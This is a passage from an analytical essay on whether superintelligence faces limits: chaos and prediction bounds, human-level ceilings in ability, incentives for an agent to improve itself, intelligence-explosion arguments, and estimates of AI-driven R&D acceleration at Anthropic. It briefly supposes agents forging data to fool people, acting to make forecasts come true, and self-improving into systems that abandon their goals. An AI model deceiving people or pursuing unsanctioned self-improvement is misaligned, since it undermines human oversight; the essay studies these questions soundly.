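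*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that it is very difficult to show that people have already found all of the world's predictable structure, leaving a superintelligence only chaos to deal with. Any argument for that claim must also leave room for the further progress we expect people to make. This is probably the best support for the second premise, but it applies less well to fields that people understand thoroughly. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that whatever a superintelligence built to produce energy would be something people had at least considered, because the physics is so constrained. For example, a square metre of ground in full sunshine receives about 1,000 watts, and a good solar panel already turns more than a fifth of that into electricity, so no design could produce five times as much from the same sunlight.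 If Chollet is right that intelligence itself has an upper bound, that would also weaken the premise.

The third step is valid, but it matters which strategies a proof covers. Chemistry gives us good reason to believe that no chemical reagent can turn lead into gold. That limit holds for even the most brilliant chemist, but it doesn't cover particle accelerators. Between 2015 and 2018, some lead nuclei passing close to each other at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, turned into gold. The total was only about 29 trillionths of a gram, so getting around a limit isn't always worth much.

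Some limits apply to every strategy because they follow from logic, the laws of physics or the available information. Results about chaos mostly limit forecasts, and results about hard search problems mostly limit methods that must solve every case. An agent can often avoid these last two limits if it needs neither a forecast nor a method that solves every case.

### Stopping an epidemic without forecasting it

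A commenter on the LessWrong version of Heninger and Johnson's essay on chaos proposed asking a trustworthy AI only for plans, such as irrigation for a farmer who can't foresee the rain, that don't rely on unpredictable things. Vaccination is another such plan.

Suppose one person with a new disease arrives in a large city, and each case infects R others on average. Nobody knows whether R is 2, 3 or 5. In the simplest model, the tenth round of infection contains R¹⁰ new cases, which is about 1,000 if R is 2 and about 10 million if R is 5. Chance also matters, since the first patient might infect nobody or might infect many people at a wedding.

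The city could instead vaccinate 90% of its people beforehand with a vaccine that fully protects 95% of those who receive it. Then 85.5% are immune, and each case infects 0.145R others. If that number is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.145R) cases, including the first.

| Infections per case (R) | New cases in the tenth round, no vaccination | Average size of the whole outbreak, with vaccination |
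|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 59,049 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 9,765,625 | 3.6 |

Without vaccination, the forecast varies by a factor of almost 10,000. With it, the outbreak stays tiny in all three cases, so the city doesn't need to know which one is true. The plan works for any R below about 6.9. Measles infects more than ten people per case in a population without immunity, so the plan would fail against it unless the city vaccinated more people or had a better vaccine. In many places, the campaign that eradicated smallpox used a cheaper method. Health workers looked for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, which required them to notice outbreaks quickly but not to predict them.

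*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that an AI would react to events as they happen, as a chess expert does, rather than make one plan that allows for every possibility. It quotes Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner, who had no evidence that superforecasters could foresee attacks like those of 11 September 2001, but plenty that they could forecast what happened next, such as whether the United States would threaten military action. It concludes that the limits of prediction don't limit what AI can do very much. That is reasonable for goals that allow an agent to react, but not for every goal.

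An agent can also get around a limit by preparing for several possibilities at once. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that an AI could take its ten best guesses about how something works and build a device that functions whichever guess is right. It cites GPS, whose designers allowed for satellite clocks to run with or without Einstein's corrections. The method works when there are few possibilities. An agent facing 20 independent yes-or-no uncertainties would have to prepare for more than a million combinations.

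Vaccination also replaces one limit with others, since somebody has to develop the vaccine and make enough of it, and most people have to agree to take it.

### A forecast that no agent can improve

An agent has less room to change the problem when its goal is itself a prediction. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) modeled an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule and argued that it can improve its predictions only so far by modifying itself. He concluded that the fear of an AI rapidly making itself superintelligent is misplaced, and that policymakers should worry more about who has access to data. His conclusion is too broad, because an agent may be able to collect more data or, like the city with the vaccine, may not need the forecast. The limit he describes matters most for an agent that wants the forecast for its own sake and cannot collect more data.

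Even then, an agent that wants its forecast to be correct can sometimes make it come true. For example, someone who predicted that a shop will burn down can set fire to it. To rule this out, the agent must be unable to influence the outcome.

The space probe Voyager 1 is about a light-day from Earth and gets its power from decaying plutonium. Suppose an agent on Earth wants to predict, for each of the next 20 minutes, whether the number of plutonium atoms that decay on the probe will be odd or even. The agent cannot affect the probe for about a day, because no signal travels faster than light. According to quantum theory, no earlier measurement could reveal when a particular atom will decay. Each guess therefore has a 50% chance of being right, and the chance of getting all 20 right is one in 1,048,576, whether the agent is a child or a superintelligence. The agent could later forge the probe's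 data and fool everybody, but that would not correct any errors in its forecast.

This limit depends on physicists being right about light and radioactive decay. Voyager is in the real world, at the rich end of Yudkowsky's spectrum, but the known laws let us prove a bound for this goal, so the domain fails his second condition. For curing a disease, by contrast, nobody has a comparable proof that a better treatment is impossible, and the only way to learn how much room for improvement there is is to look for better treatments.

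## How much room there is above human ability

Even where nobody has proved a limit, more intelligence would add little if people were already close to the best any mind could do. Several writers think people are that close, at least for many of the things people care about.

### Chollet's ball

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require a person or machine to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In March 2026 he wrote that intelligence is a "conversion ratio", meaning roughly how much skill an agent gets from a given amount of experience, and that this ratio has a best possible value. He thinks people are wrong to imagine intelligence as a quantity like height, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. He compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, since eventually the ball is so round that more work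 hardly changes it. He added that clever individuals aren't quite at the limit yet.

There might be little room above human ability. Suppose a person needs 100 examples to learn something that the best possible learner could learn from 80. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, the best learner's error after 100 examples would be only about 11% smaller than the person's.

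Nobody has measured how efficient people are, though, and Chollet's limit leaves out much of what makes an agent effective. He treats processing speed, working memory and perfect recall as separate advantages of machines, which people can mostly get from external tools. But all three help an agent predict, plan and search, so they are part of its cognitive ability. A machine that learned no more from each page than a person does, but read a thousand times as fast, could learn far more in a year. Chollet could therefore be right about how efficient people are, and returns to cognitive ability could still be high.

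In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell objects to the point about external tools. You can write 500 variables in a notebook, but you can only think about around seven at once, so you will miss a pattern that involves all 500 together. Biologists had supercomputers for decades and still couldn't predict protein structures well until AlphaFold. Chollet might answer that AlphaFold is an external tool too. But if tools include AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, the claim that people with tools are near the limit doesn't tell us how much room there is above people.

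Towell accepts that ARC is evidence for human efficiency, because people score about 85% and AI systems scored much lower, but that comparison is out of date. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on the original version using a great deal of computing power. That score doesn't refute Chollet, because his ratio takes experience into account and o3 had learned from far more text than any person could read.

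### Smith's three routes

The economist Noah Smith suggested in 2025 that people may be near the theoretical maximum at finding patterns in sparse data, forming judgements and putting them into words. In a July 2026 essay, republished by Asia Times, he wrote that this may be because we have only limited data about the world, and because in chaotic systems extracting more from it can take impossibly large resources. He also points out that daily life has changed little even though AI is now better than people at many mental tasks.

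Smith's example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he discusses mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person if you asked him where to get lunch. Smith doubts that AI will ever be much better at recommending lunch than the most thoughtful people. The example is weaker than it looks, because Tao doesn't know your tastes. Someone who had watched you eat a thousand meals might give much better advice without being any smarter. Choosing a good lunch is also easy, since most nearby restaurants are probably fine.

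Smith still thinks that AI could transform production. People can run more copies of it by building more data centres, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. AI could also learn skills that nobody has written down. For example, the German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. The technique consists of many small tricks spread among the company's employees. Sensors and cameras in a factory might let an AI learn these tricks and suggest improvements.

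His third possibility is what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp but not so complicated that they amount to chaos. Language may be an example, since linguists never found simple rules that let a computer talk like a person, but language models can. Plasma, turbulence or the economy might have such regularities too.

In the comments on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, a reader objected that engineers already control systems they don't fully understand, using simple devices that respond quickly to deviations. Smith asked why nobody had ever produced natural language that way, but agreed with the reader that the whole essay was speculative.

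Copying minds and recording factory tricks could greatly raise output without any mind becoming better than ours. But an agent that finds a cloud law, a pattern no person can find, predicts better than people do. This is true even if Smith is right to credit such laws to a computer's ability to hold vast amounts of data and not to its intelligence. If many cloud laws exist, people are far below the limit in the fields those laws govern.

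### Why brains stopped growing

Another argument for a nearby limit is based on natural selection. Humans dominate other animals largely because of their intelligence, so selection should have kept raising it until more intelligence no longer gave an advantage. On this view, returns flatten at roughly the human level.

But natural selection stops raising a trait when a further increase would harm reproduction as much as it helps, even if the benefit would still be large. An adult brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, so a person with a brain 10% larger would need roughly 2% more food. Bigger heads also make childbirth more dangerous. Machines face neither problem. A brain uses about 20 watts, and that much electricity would cost around seven cents a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Today's AI systems use far more power than a brain, but a data centre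 can draw it from the grid and isn't limited to the energy one body can get from food.

Selection also mostly favours traits that help an individual's own genes. If one person invents a better fish trap and the whole band copies it, everyone gets more fish, but only the inventor bears the burden of the larger brain. Intelligence could therefore be much more useful to the group than the strength of selection for it would suggest. The argument also considers only how useful intelligence was to foragers, who didn't need abilities such as designing computer chips.

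Human brains have not grown for at least 100,000 years. We should expect this whether larger brains stopped bringing further benefits or the drawbacks of further growth grew to match the benefits, so it doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

### Leaders who aren't the cleverest people

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), make a narrower claim. They expect AI to surpass people at engineering, hacking and much of science, but they think better information processing brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy. The further ahead a planner looks, the more uncertain the future becomes, until a sophisticated forecast does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI, and doubt that the all-AI company would have a decisive advantage.

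Their evidence includes the Swedish army test scores discussed earlier. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for Swedish men (a standard deviation is 15 IQ points), members of parliament averaged 0.7, and doctors averaged 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

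That inference fails because very able people are rare. If each extra standard deviation of ability multiplied a man's chance of running a large company by 2.34, without limit, a man three standard deviations above the mean would be nearly 13 times as likely to get the job as an average man. But only about one man in 740 is at least that able, so if ability follows a bell curve, chief executives would still average only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean (ln 2.34), which matches the Swedish figure. For them to average three, each standard deviation would have to multiply the chance by about 20. The modest average is therefore compatible with a chance that keeps rising with ability.

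Another objection, from a reader's comment on the essay, is that Barak and Edelman class scientists' work as short-term, although some of the cleverest people do work that depends on distant and uncertain results. Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, was a long-term strategy whose value wasn't at all obvious until Grigori Perelman completed it.

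*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, is a larger study of the same army tests. It covered 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies. The median head of a large company had higher cognitive ability than 83% of men, and scored higher than 92% on an interview that assessed persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The interview had almost twice the weight of cognitive ability in predicting who became a chief executive, and height also had some weight.

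Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the rest of the population, and Adams and colleagues could attribute only about a tenth of the premium to these three traits. More than a hundred times as many men in lower management had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest, according to Science Norway, that many of the cleverest people may not want the pressure of the job. That can't be the whole explanation, since so many men with these traits were already pursuing management careers. Adams and colleagues found that pay rose almost in a straight line with the traits, though the relation was weak.

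### Top earners in three countries

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), the best-known evidence for a plateau, used test scores and wages for 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

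A study of more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway, by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö, did not find the same plateau. Marginal Revolution quotes it in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). In both countries, average ability rose fastest with earnings among the highest earners. The top 1% scored one standard deviation above median earners, who scored half a standard deviation above the bottom 1%.

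Terviö's earlier note on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), called the difference from Sweden a mystery. Both armies grade ability on a nine-point scale whose top grade doesn't distinguish among people more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, but Terviö got almost the same curve from finer scores. Wages may also be an incomplete measure of success. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that ability predicted Swedish men's income from capital much better than their earnings from work.

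Terviö distinguishes the average ability of people at a given level of earnings from how much people of a given ability earn. Only the second bears directly on returns to ability. Luck and family connections can lift people of ordinary ability into the top 1% of earners, which lowers the average ability there even if extra ability raises everyone's earnings. In Finland, average earnings rose with ability at every level, and slightly faster near the top.

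### No threshold within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed American children who scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at about 13. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, 2010) divided 2,385 of them into quarters by their score on the mathematics section of the SAT, a university admissions test, and compared their achievements 25 or more years later. The table shows the odds of each outcome for the top quarter divided by the odds for the bottom quarter.

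| Outcome | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|
| Doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 18.2 |
| Tenure in one of those fields at a top-50 university | 7.7 |
| At least one patent | 6.1 |
| At least one publication in those fields | 5.9 |
| Income in the top 5% | 3.3 |
| Any doctorate, including medicine and law | 2.7 |

Ability clearly predicts success even among children who are all in the top 1%. The ratios don't show how much ability alone contributed, since children who are exceptionally good at mathematics often enjoy it more and may get better teaching. The difference was eighteenfold for science doctorates but threefold for income, which suggests that the same extra ability helps much more with some goals than with others.

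*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) followed 1,650 participants for about four decades. By then, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. Both rates are far higher than we would expect in the general population, and the number of executives suggests that exceptional ability is useful for running a company. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) found similarly rare achievements in a second group of exceptionally able children, from Duke University's talent search.

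Lubinski and Benbow (2021) think the threshold in earlier studies came from the studies' design. To detect differences at the top, a study needs a test hard enough that the ablest children don't all get full marks, outcomes rare enough to separate them, and decades of follow-up. In *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski (2016) writes that the top 1% spans more than a third of the range of ability, from an IQ of about 137 to over 200. That fraction depends on the scale. On the usual bell curve, fewer than one person in 70 billion would have an IQ of 200.

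### Beyond the range of human scores

All of these studies describe people, whose brains work at about the same speed and have much the same working memory. Differences in charm, health, family wealth and luck can therefore outweigh differences in ability. Height is a poor predictor of earnings among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall, but a player twice as tall as the others would dominate the game.

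With eight billion people on a bell curve, the highest IQ would be a little over six standard deviations above the mean, so nobody has data beyond that point. The study of precocious children makes a plateau just above the human average unlikely for science, but it can't show whether returns to intelligence stay high far above the ablest person. A plateau among Swedish wage earners can't show that returns stay low there either.

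Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that machines could far exceed human ability. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, completing a year of human thought in about 53 minutes.

The argument from speed is persuasive about how much thinking a machine could do, but less so about how much it would achieve. Even a millionfold gain in speed barely helps with an exponential search, and a fast machine would still have to wait for experiments. Speed should help most where people already have the information they need and mainly lack time to think about it.

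### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics is such a field, and it provides the clearest evidence that AI can surpass human experts. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that one of its models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. That earned a gold medal, but some contestants scored higher. A year later, according to Smith, an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years.

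The conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It says that if such a rule stretches or shrinks volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another rule of the same type can always undo it. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture. The counterexample was hard to find but is fairly easy to check, because a computer can calculate the factor and confirm that the rule sends two different lists to the same result.

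Smith also reports that AI solved an important question in quantum cryptography, and that the best systems now easily solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's claims about matrix multiplication and the exponential-time hypothesis, described earlier, would be larger advances if independent checks confirm them.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people working together with ordinary computers are near the limit in mathematics. The Jacobian counterexample needed no new data, and generations of mathematicians had looked for an answer. Chollet could still say that the machine succeeded through speed and memory, and that its conversion ratio was no better than ours. But the machine would still have helped anyone who wanted the conjecture settled. Tao, whom Smith calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution, so people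 can apparently follow some results that they couldn't find.

Mathematics is unusually favourable to a more capable mind because it has no noise, requires no experiments, and often lets a machine check its own attempts easily. In other fields, the gap between AI and the best humans varies. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts the highest human chess rating ever at 2882 and the best engines above 3600, while in forecasting AI has so far only matched the best people.

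### Why a plateau doesn't carry over

People can level off at a task for several reasons, only some of which would also stop a machine. No person or machine can do better than perfect play at noughts and crosses, and chance limits how well either can predict hit songs. But before computers, people who did calculations for a living levelled off because human brains are slow at arithmetic, and a cheap calculator now beats all of them.

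If we know only that the cleverest people do no better than fairly clever ones, we can't tell which of these explanations is right. We also need evidence about the task itself, such as a proof that perfect play leads to a draw, a repeated experiment like the one with the eight music worlds, or a test of an agent built very differently from us.

Towell makes a similar point with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which every learning method does equally well on average across all possible problems. On this view, the human mind can be near the limit only for the sort of problem it evolved to handle. The theorem is of limited use because most of the problems it averages over have no pattern to learn, while the real world is full of patterns. But the ceiling on a task still depends on the task's rules and the information available, so people could be close to the ceiling when they choose lunch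 and far below it when they predict how a protein folds.

Success in one field doesn't guarantee success in another. An AI that can refute an 87-year-old conjecture may be no better than an experienced manager at deciding which product a company should launch, because the result depends on customers and rivals whose choices it can't observe. Barak and Edelman's claim could therefore hold for chief executives but not for engineers, or the reverse. To test it, researchers would have to put human and AI managers in charge of similar companies for several years and compare the results.

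## When further self-improvement stops paying

An agent should keep improving itself as long as the gain in expected success is worth more than what it gives up, including time, money and the best other use of both. In the running model, an agent of ability a succeeds with probability c/(1 + e^(−a)). Suppose the agent starts at a = 0 and each step of 2 in ability uses resources worth 0.08 of the goal's value. A step is then worthwhile only if it raises the probability of success by more than eight percentage points. The table shows what each step adds, as a fraction of the goal's value.

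| Goal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Steps worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, ceiling 1 | 0.381 | 0.101 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 2 |
| One goal, ceiling 0.7 | 0.267 | 0.071 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Ten separate goals, ceiling 1 | 3.808 | 1.012 | 0.155 | 0.021 | 3 |
| Ten separate goals, ceiling 0.7 | 2.666 | 0.709 | 0.109 | 0.015 | 3 |
| One plan with ten stages, ceiling 1 | 0.280 | 0.553 | 0.142 | 0.021 | 3 |

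With ten goals, each step has to be done only once but helps with all ten, so the agent takes three steps even when the ceiling is 0.7. The ten-stage plan also justifies three steps, but because every stage has to work. But if each stage had a ceiling of 0.7, the plan could succeed at most 2.8% of the time, and the agent shouldn't take even one step.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop improving itself too early. For a plan with 100 stages and a ceiling of 1, the first step raises the chance of success from practically zero to about three in a million, far less than the 0.08 gain needed to justify it. Four steps together raise the chance to 97%, well above the 0.32 needed to justify all four.

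An agent can sometimes do better by retrying a goal than by improving itself again. After one step of self-improvement, an agent with one goal and a ceiling of 1 succeeds 88.1% of the time. A second step would raise that to 98.2%, while a second attempt at the goal would raise it to 98.6% if failures are independent and do no damage. The agent should therefore try again if another attempt uses less than the 0.08 that a second step requires.

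Salib worries that an improved system might not share the original's goals, and this risk also makes self-improvement less worthwhile. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the second step produces a system that abandons the goal. The step then raises the chance of success only to 95.3%, a gain of 7.2 points, and is no longer worth taking.

### Which goals stop paying first

Self-improvement stops helping earliest for an agent that only wants to predict something it can't influence. The agent guessing the atomic decays on Voyager 1 gains nothing from improving itself. If there is a pattern to learn, a forecaster gains until its learning error is small. It can't then switch to an easier way of reaching its goal, as a farmer can by installing irrigation.

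Self-improvement also stops being worthwhile early for a single goal that depends mostly on chance. If the ceiling on the probability of success is below about 0.21, even the first step adds less than 0.08. A songwriter who wants one particular song to become a hit may face such a ceiling. An agent that already succeeds almost every time also has little to gain. If it starts at a = 4, it can gain at most 1.8 percentage points.

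Long plans justify more improvement, as long as no stage depends heavily on luck. Goals that grow with the agent's resources, such as making as many paperclips as possible, justify more still. Near the ceiling, each improvement step adds about 1/7.4 as much as the one before, so multiplying the number of goals by 7.4 justifies roughly one more step. An agent with a million separate goals and a ceiling of 1 would take nine steps, and one with a billion would take twelve. An agent that reinvests its winnings, like Kelly's gambler, has even more reason to continue.

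In a contest, there may be no point at which rivals should stop improving. Suppose two equal rivals compete for one prize, and the chance of winning depends on the gap between their abilities. One step of improvement costs 8% of the prize and raises a player's chance from 50% to 88% if the other stands still. Both take it, so both stay at 50%. After six rounds, each has spent 48% of the prize and still has a 50% chance of winning it. The seventh step is still worth taking, because a player who skips it while the rival takes it falls to 12%. They stop when they master the game, when improvement gets more expensive, or when one of them falls too far behind to catch up.

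### What the convergence claim needs

Bostrom's claim that many kinds of agent would want cognitive enhancement requires only that improvement have a positive net return at the agent's present level. In the first row of the table, returns have almost vanished by a = 6, yet an agent that starts at 0 still climbs to 4, where its odds of success are 55 to 1 instead of even. If returns to intelligence flatten far above the human level, an agent near the human level still has a reason to improve until it gets there. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that for most goals the improvements available to the agent now have a negative net return.

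Most errands probably meet that condition if a step uses up 0.08 of their value, but many wouldn't if it used up 0.001. An AI assistant that does thousands of errands, and cares about all of them, is a more extreme case of the agent with ten goals. It may therefore have use for a better mind even if each job is small.

### What makes a step cheaper

Cognitive reinvestment can lower the cost of the next step, because an agent that becomes more capable may also become better at improving itself. Let k be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible at no extra cost. If k is less than 1, one unit eventually leads to

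1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

units in total. When k is 0.5 the agent gets two units for the price of one, so a step costs 0.04 instead of 0.08, and the agent with one goal and a ceiling of 0.7 now takes its second step. Its third step adds only 0.011, so k would have to reach about 0.86 to justify it. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and improvement costs nothing except the time it takes.

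Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had made k 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean this as an argument by analogy, but it shows that the delay in each round matters as much as k. An AI can rewrite its own software quickly, but if it needs new chip factories, it has to wait for them.

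The "intelligence fizzle" described earlier corresponds to k below 1. Yudkowsky also describes an "intelligence combustion", with k slightly above 1, which he roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, the world economy is full of clever agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown about exponentially for decades. A single AI would contribute only a small part of that growth, so growth would speed up gradually as AI did more of the work.

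Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1, which would mean an "intelligence explosion". One reason is that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is weak evidence about AI research because changes that are easy for mutation and selection may be hard for engineers, and vice versa. His better reason is that an AI could improve its own equivalent of brain size or neuron speed, which people have never been able to do for themselves with agriculture, science or computers.

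### Felten's straight line

The computer scientist Edward Felten, who wrote the Princeton blog post about chess ratings discussed earlier, argued in it that machine intelligence might grow barely faster than a straight line. If skill at designing machines behaves like a chess rating, it grows only with the logarithm of the machine's intelligence I:

dI/dt ∝ log I

If a machine improves itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows roughly like T log T over a time T. A machine that went from 10 units of intelligence to 1,000 would improve only three times as fast as before. Felten accepted that nobody knows whether machine design resembles chess in this respect, but he found the resemblance very plausible and put the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion.

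His result depends on measuring skill in rating points, which are logarithms of odds. We could use the odds of winning instead. At the earlier figure of 242 rating points per tenfold increase in computing power, ten times the computing power multiplies the odds by four. Skill then grows as about the 0.6 power of I, and intelligence grows roughly like T^2.5. That is still not an explosion, but a period ten times as long would bring about 300 times as much growth, rather than slightly more than ten times. Felten also measured the chess programs' input in computing power and then applied the result to intelligence, although better algorithms can raise intelligence without more computing power.

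### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives the best-developed objection to the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such growth would have to last a long time. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Rapid growth also often stops, as it did for the world's population, which a well-known 1960 model projected would become infinite by 2026.

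Thorstad thinks AI will run into the same obstacles as other research. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow component can hold up the rest, and chips face limits on energy and transistor size. He adds that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

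Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only slightly more able than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to do his work.

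Bostrom's defence uses a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the system does the work itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time, which is 18 months in Bostrom's example. If recalcitrance is proportional to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly. To support the case for falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposes that computer capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, because chip makers needed far more researchers for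 later doublings.

Thorstad makes a strong case against growth that accelerates through many orders of magnitude, but a weaker one against a shorter burst of fast growth, which could still leave AI far ahead of people. He says that ideas become harder to find because of the nature of the problem, no matter who is working on it. That is right, but a self-improving AI also adds to the supply of researchers, and growth slows only if ideas get harder to find faster than that supply grows.

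An agent can have reason to improve itself even without an intelligence explosion. Chip makers faced falling research productivity for decades and still found the next doubling worth paying for. Thorstad's conclusion matters more for arguments about catastrophe because, as he notes, slower growth would give rival projects time to compete for power and people time to react.

In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that powerful AI will probably help make more powerful AI, but that diminishing returns will make this matter less than people imagine. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly while complementary inputs limit what it can achieve. This is mostly a claim about the success curve, so it is compatible with a high k. The claim fits AI research less well than biology, because AI research needs computers but no mice or patients. In September 2026, Amodei called for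 the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Estimates of the feedback in AI research

Economists have begun to estimate something close to k for AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities:

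1. how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises,
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable,
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient.

Progress keeps accelerating, even with no extra people or computing power, if the product of three quantities is greater than 1. One is the growth rate of algorithms' efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is assumed to be 1, because both seem to have roughly tripled every year. Another is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. This is assumed to be 6.5. The remaining quantity is how much one more ECI point raises research productivity, which must then be more than about 15%.

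Their rough estimate is that each point raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% a point, which makes the product roughly 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would mean the feedback is weaker. But they think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the current gain. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them describe the calculation as a loose first draft and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

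An acceleration from self-improvement could run out if AI speeds up only the parts of the work that are easy to check, because some of those parts have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, for example, can at most double that efficiency. New algorithms may also work best at large scale, and would then bring little benefit until more computing power is available.

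*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples, because so far the agents have mostly found the improvements within easy reach. METR tested this with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend, enough to buy about a 4% gain at the human price. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the agents contributed only small improvements.

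### Whether AI has doubled the pace

Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards if AI makes its progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Its August 2026 risk report concluded that this hadn't happened, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models' catastrophic risks had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

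METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, gives later figures, based on eleven weeks its staff spent examining Anthropic's internal data. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

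These figures are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publishing, so outsiders can't check the 80%.

Part of the speed-up may reflect a change in the kind of model. Epoch AI, which runs the ECI, found that two separate straight lines fit ECI scores better than one. The line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rose two to three times as fast as the other. METR's earlier period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes Anthropic models from before that change, which would make the earlier pace look slow.

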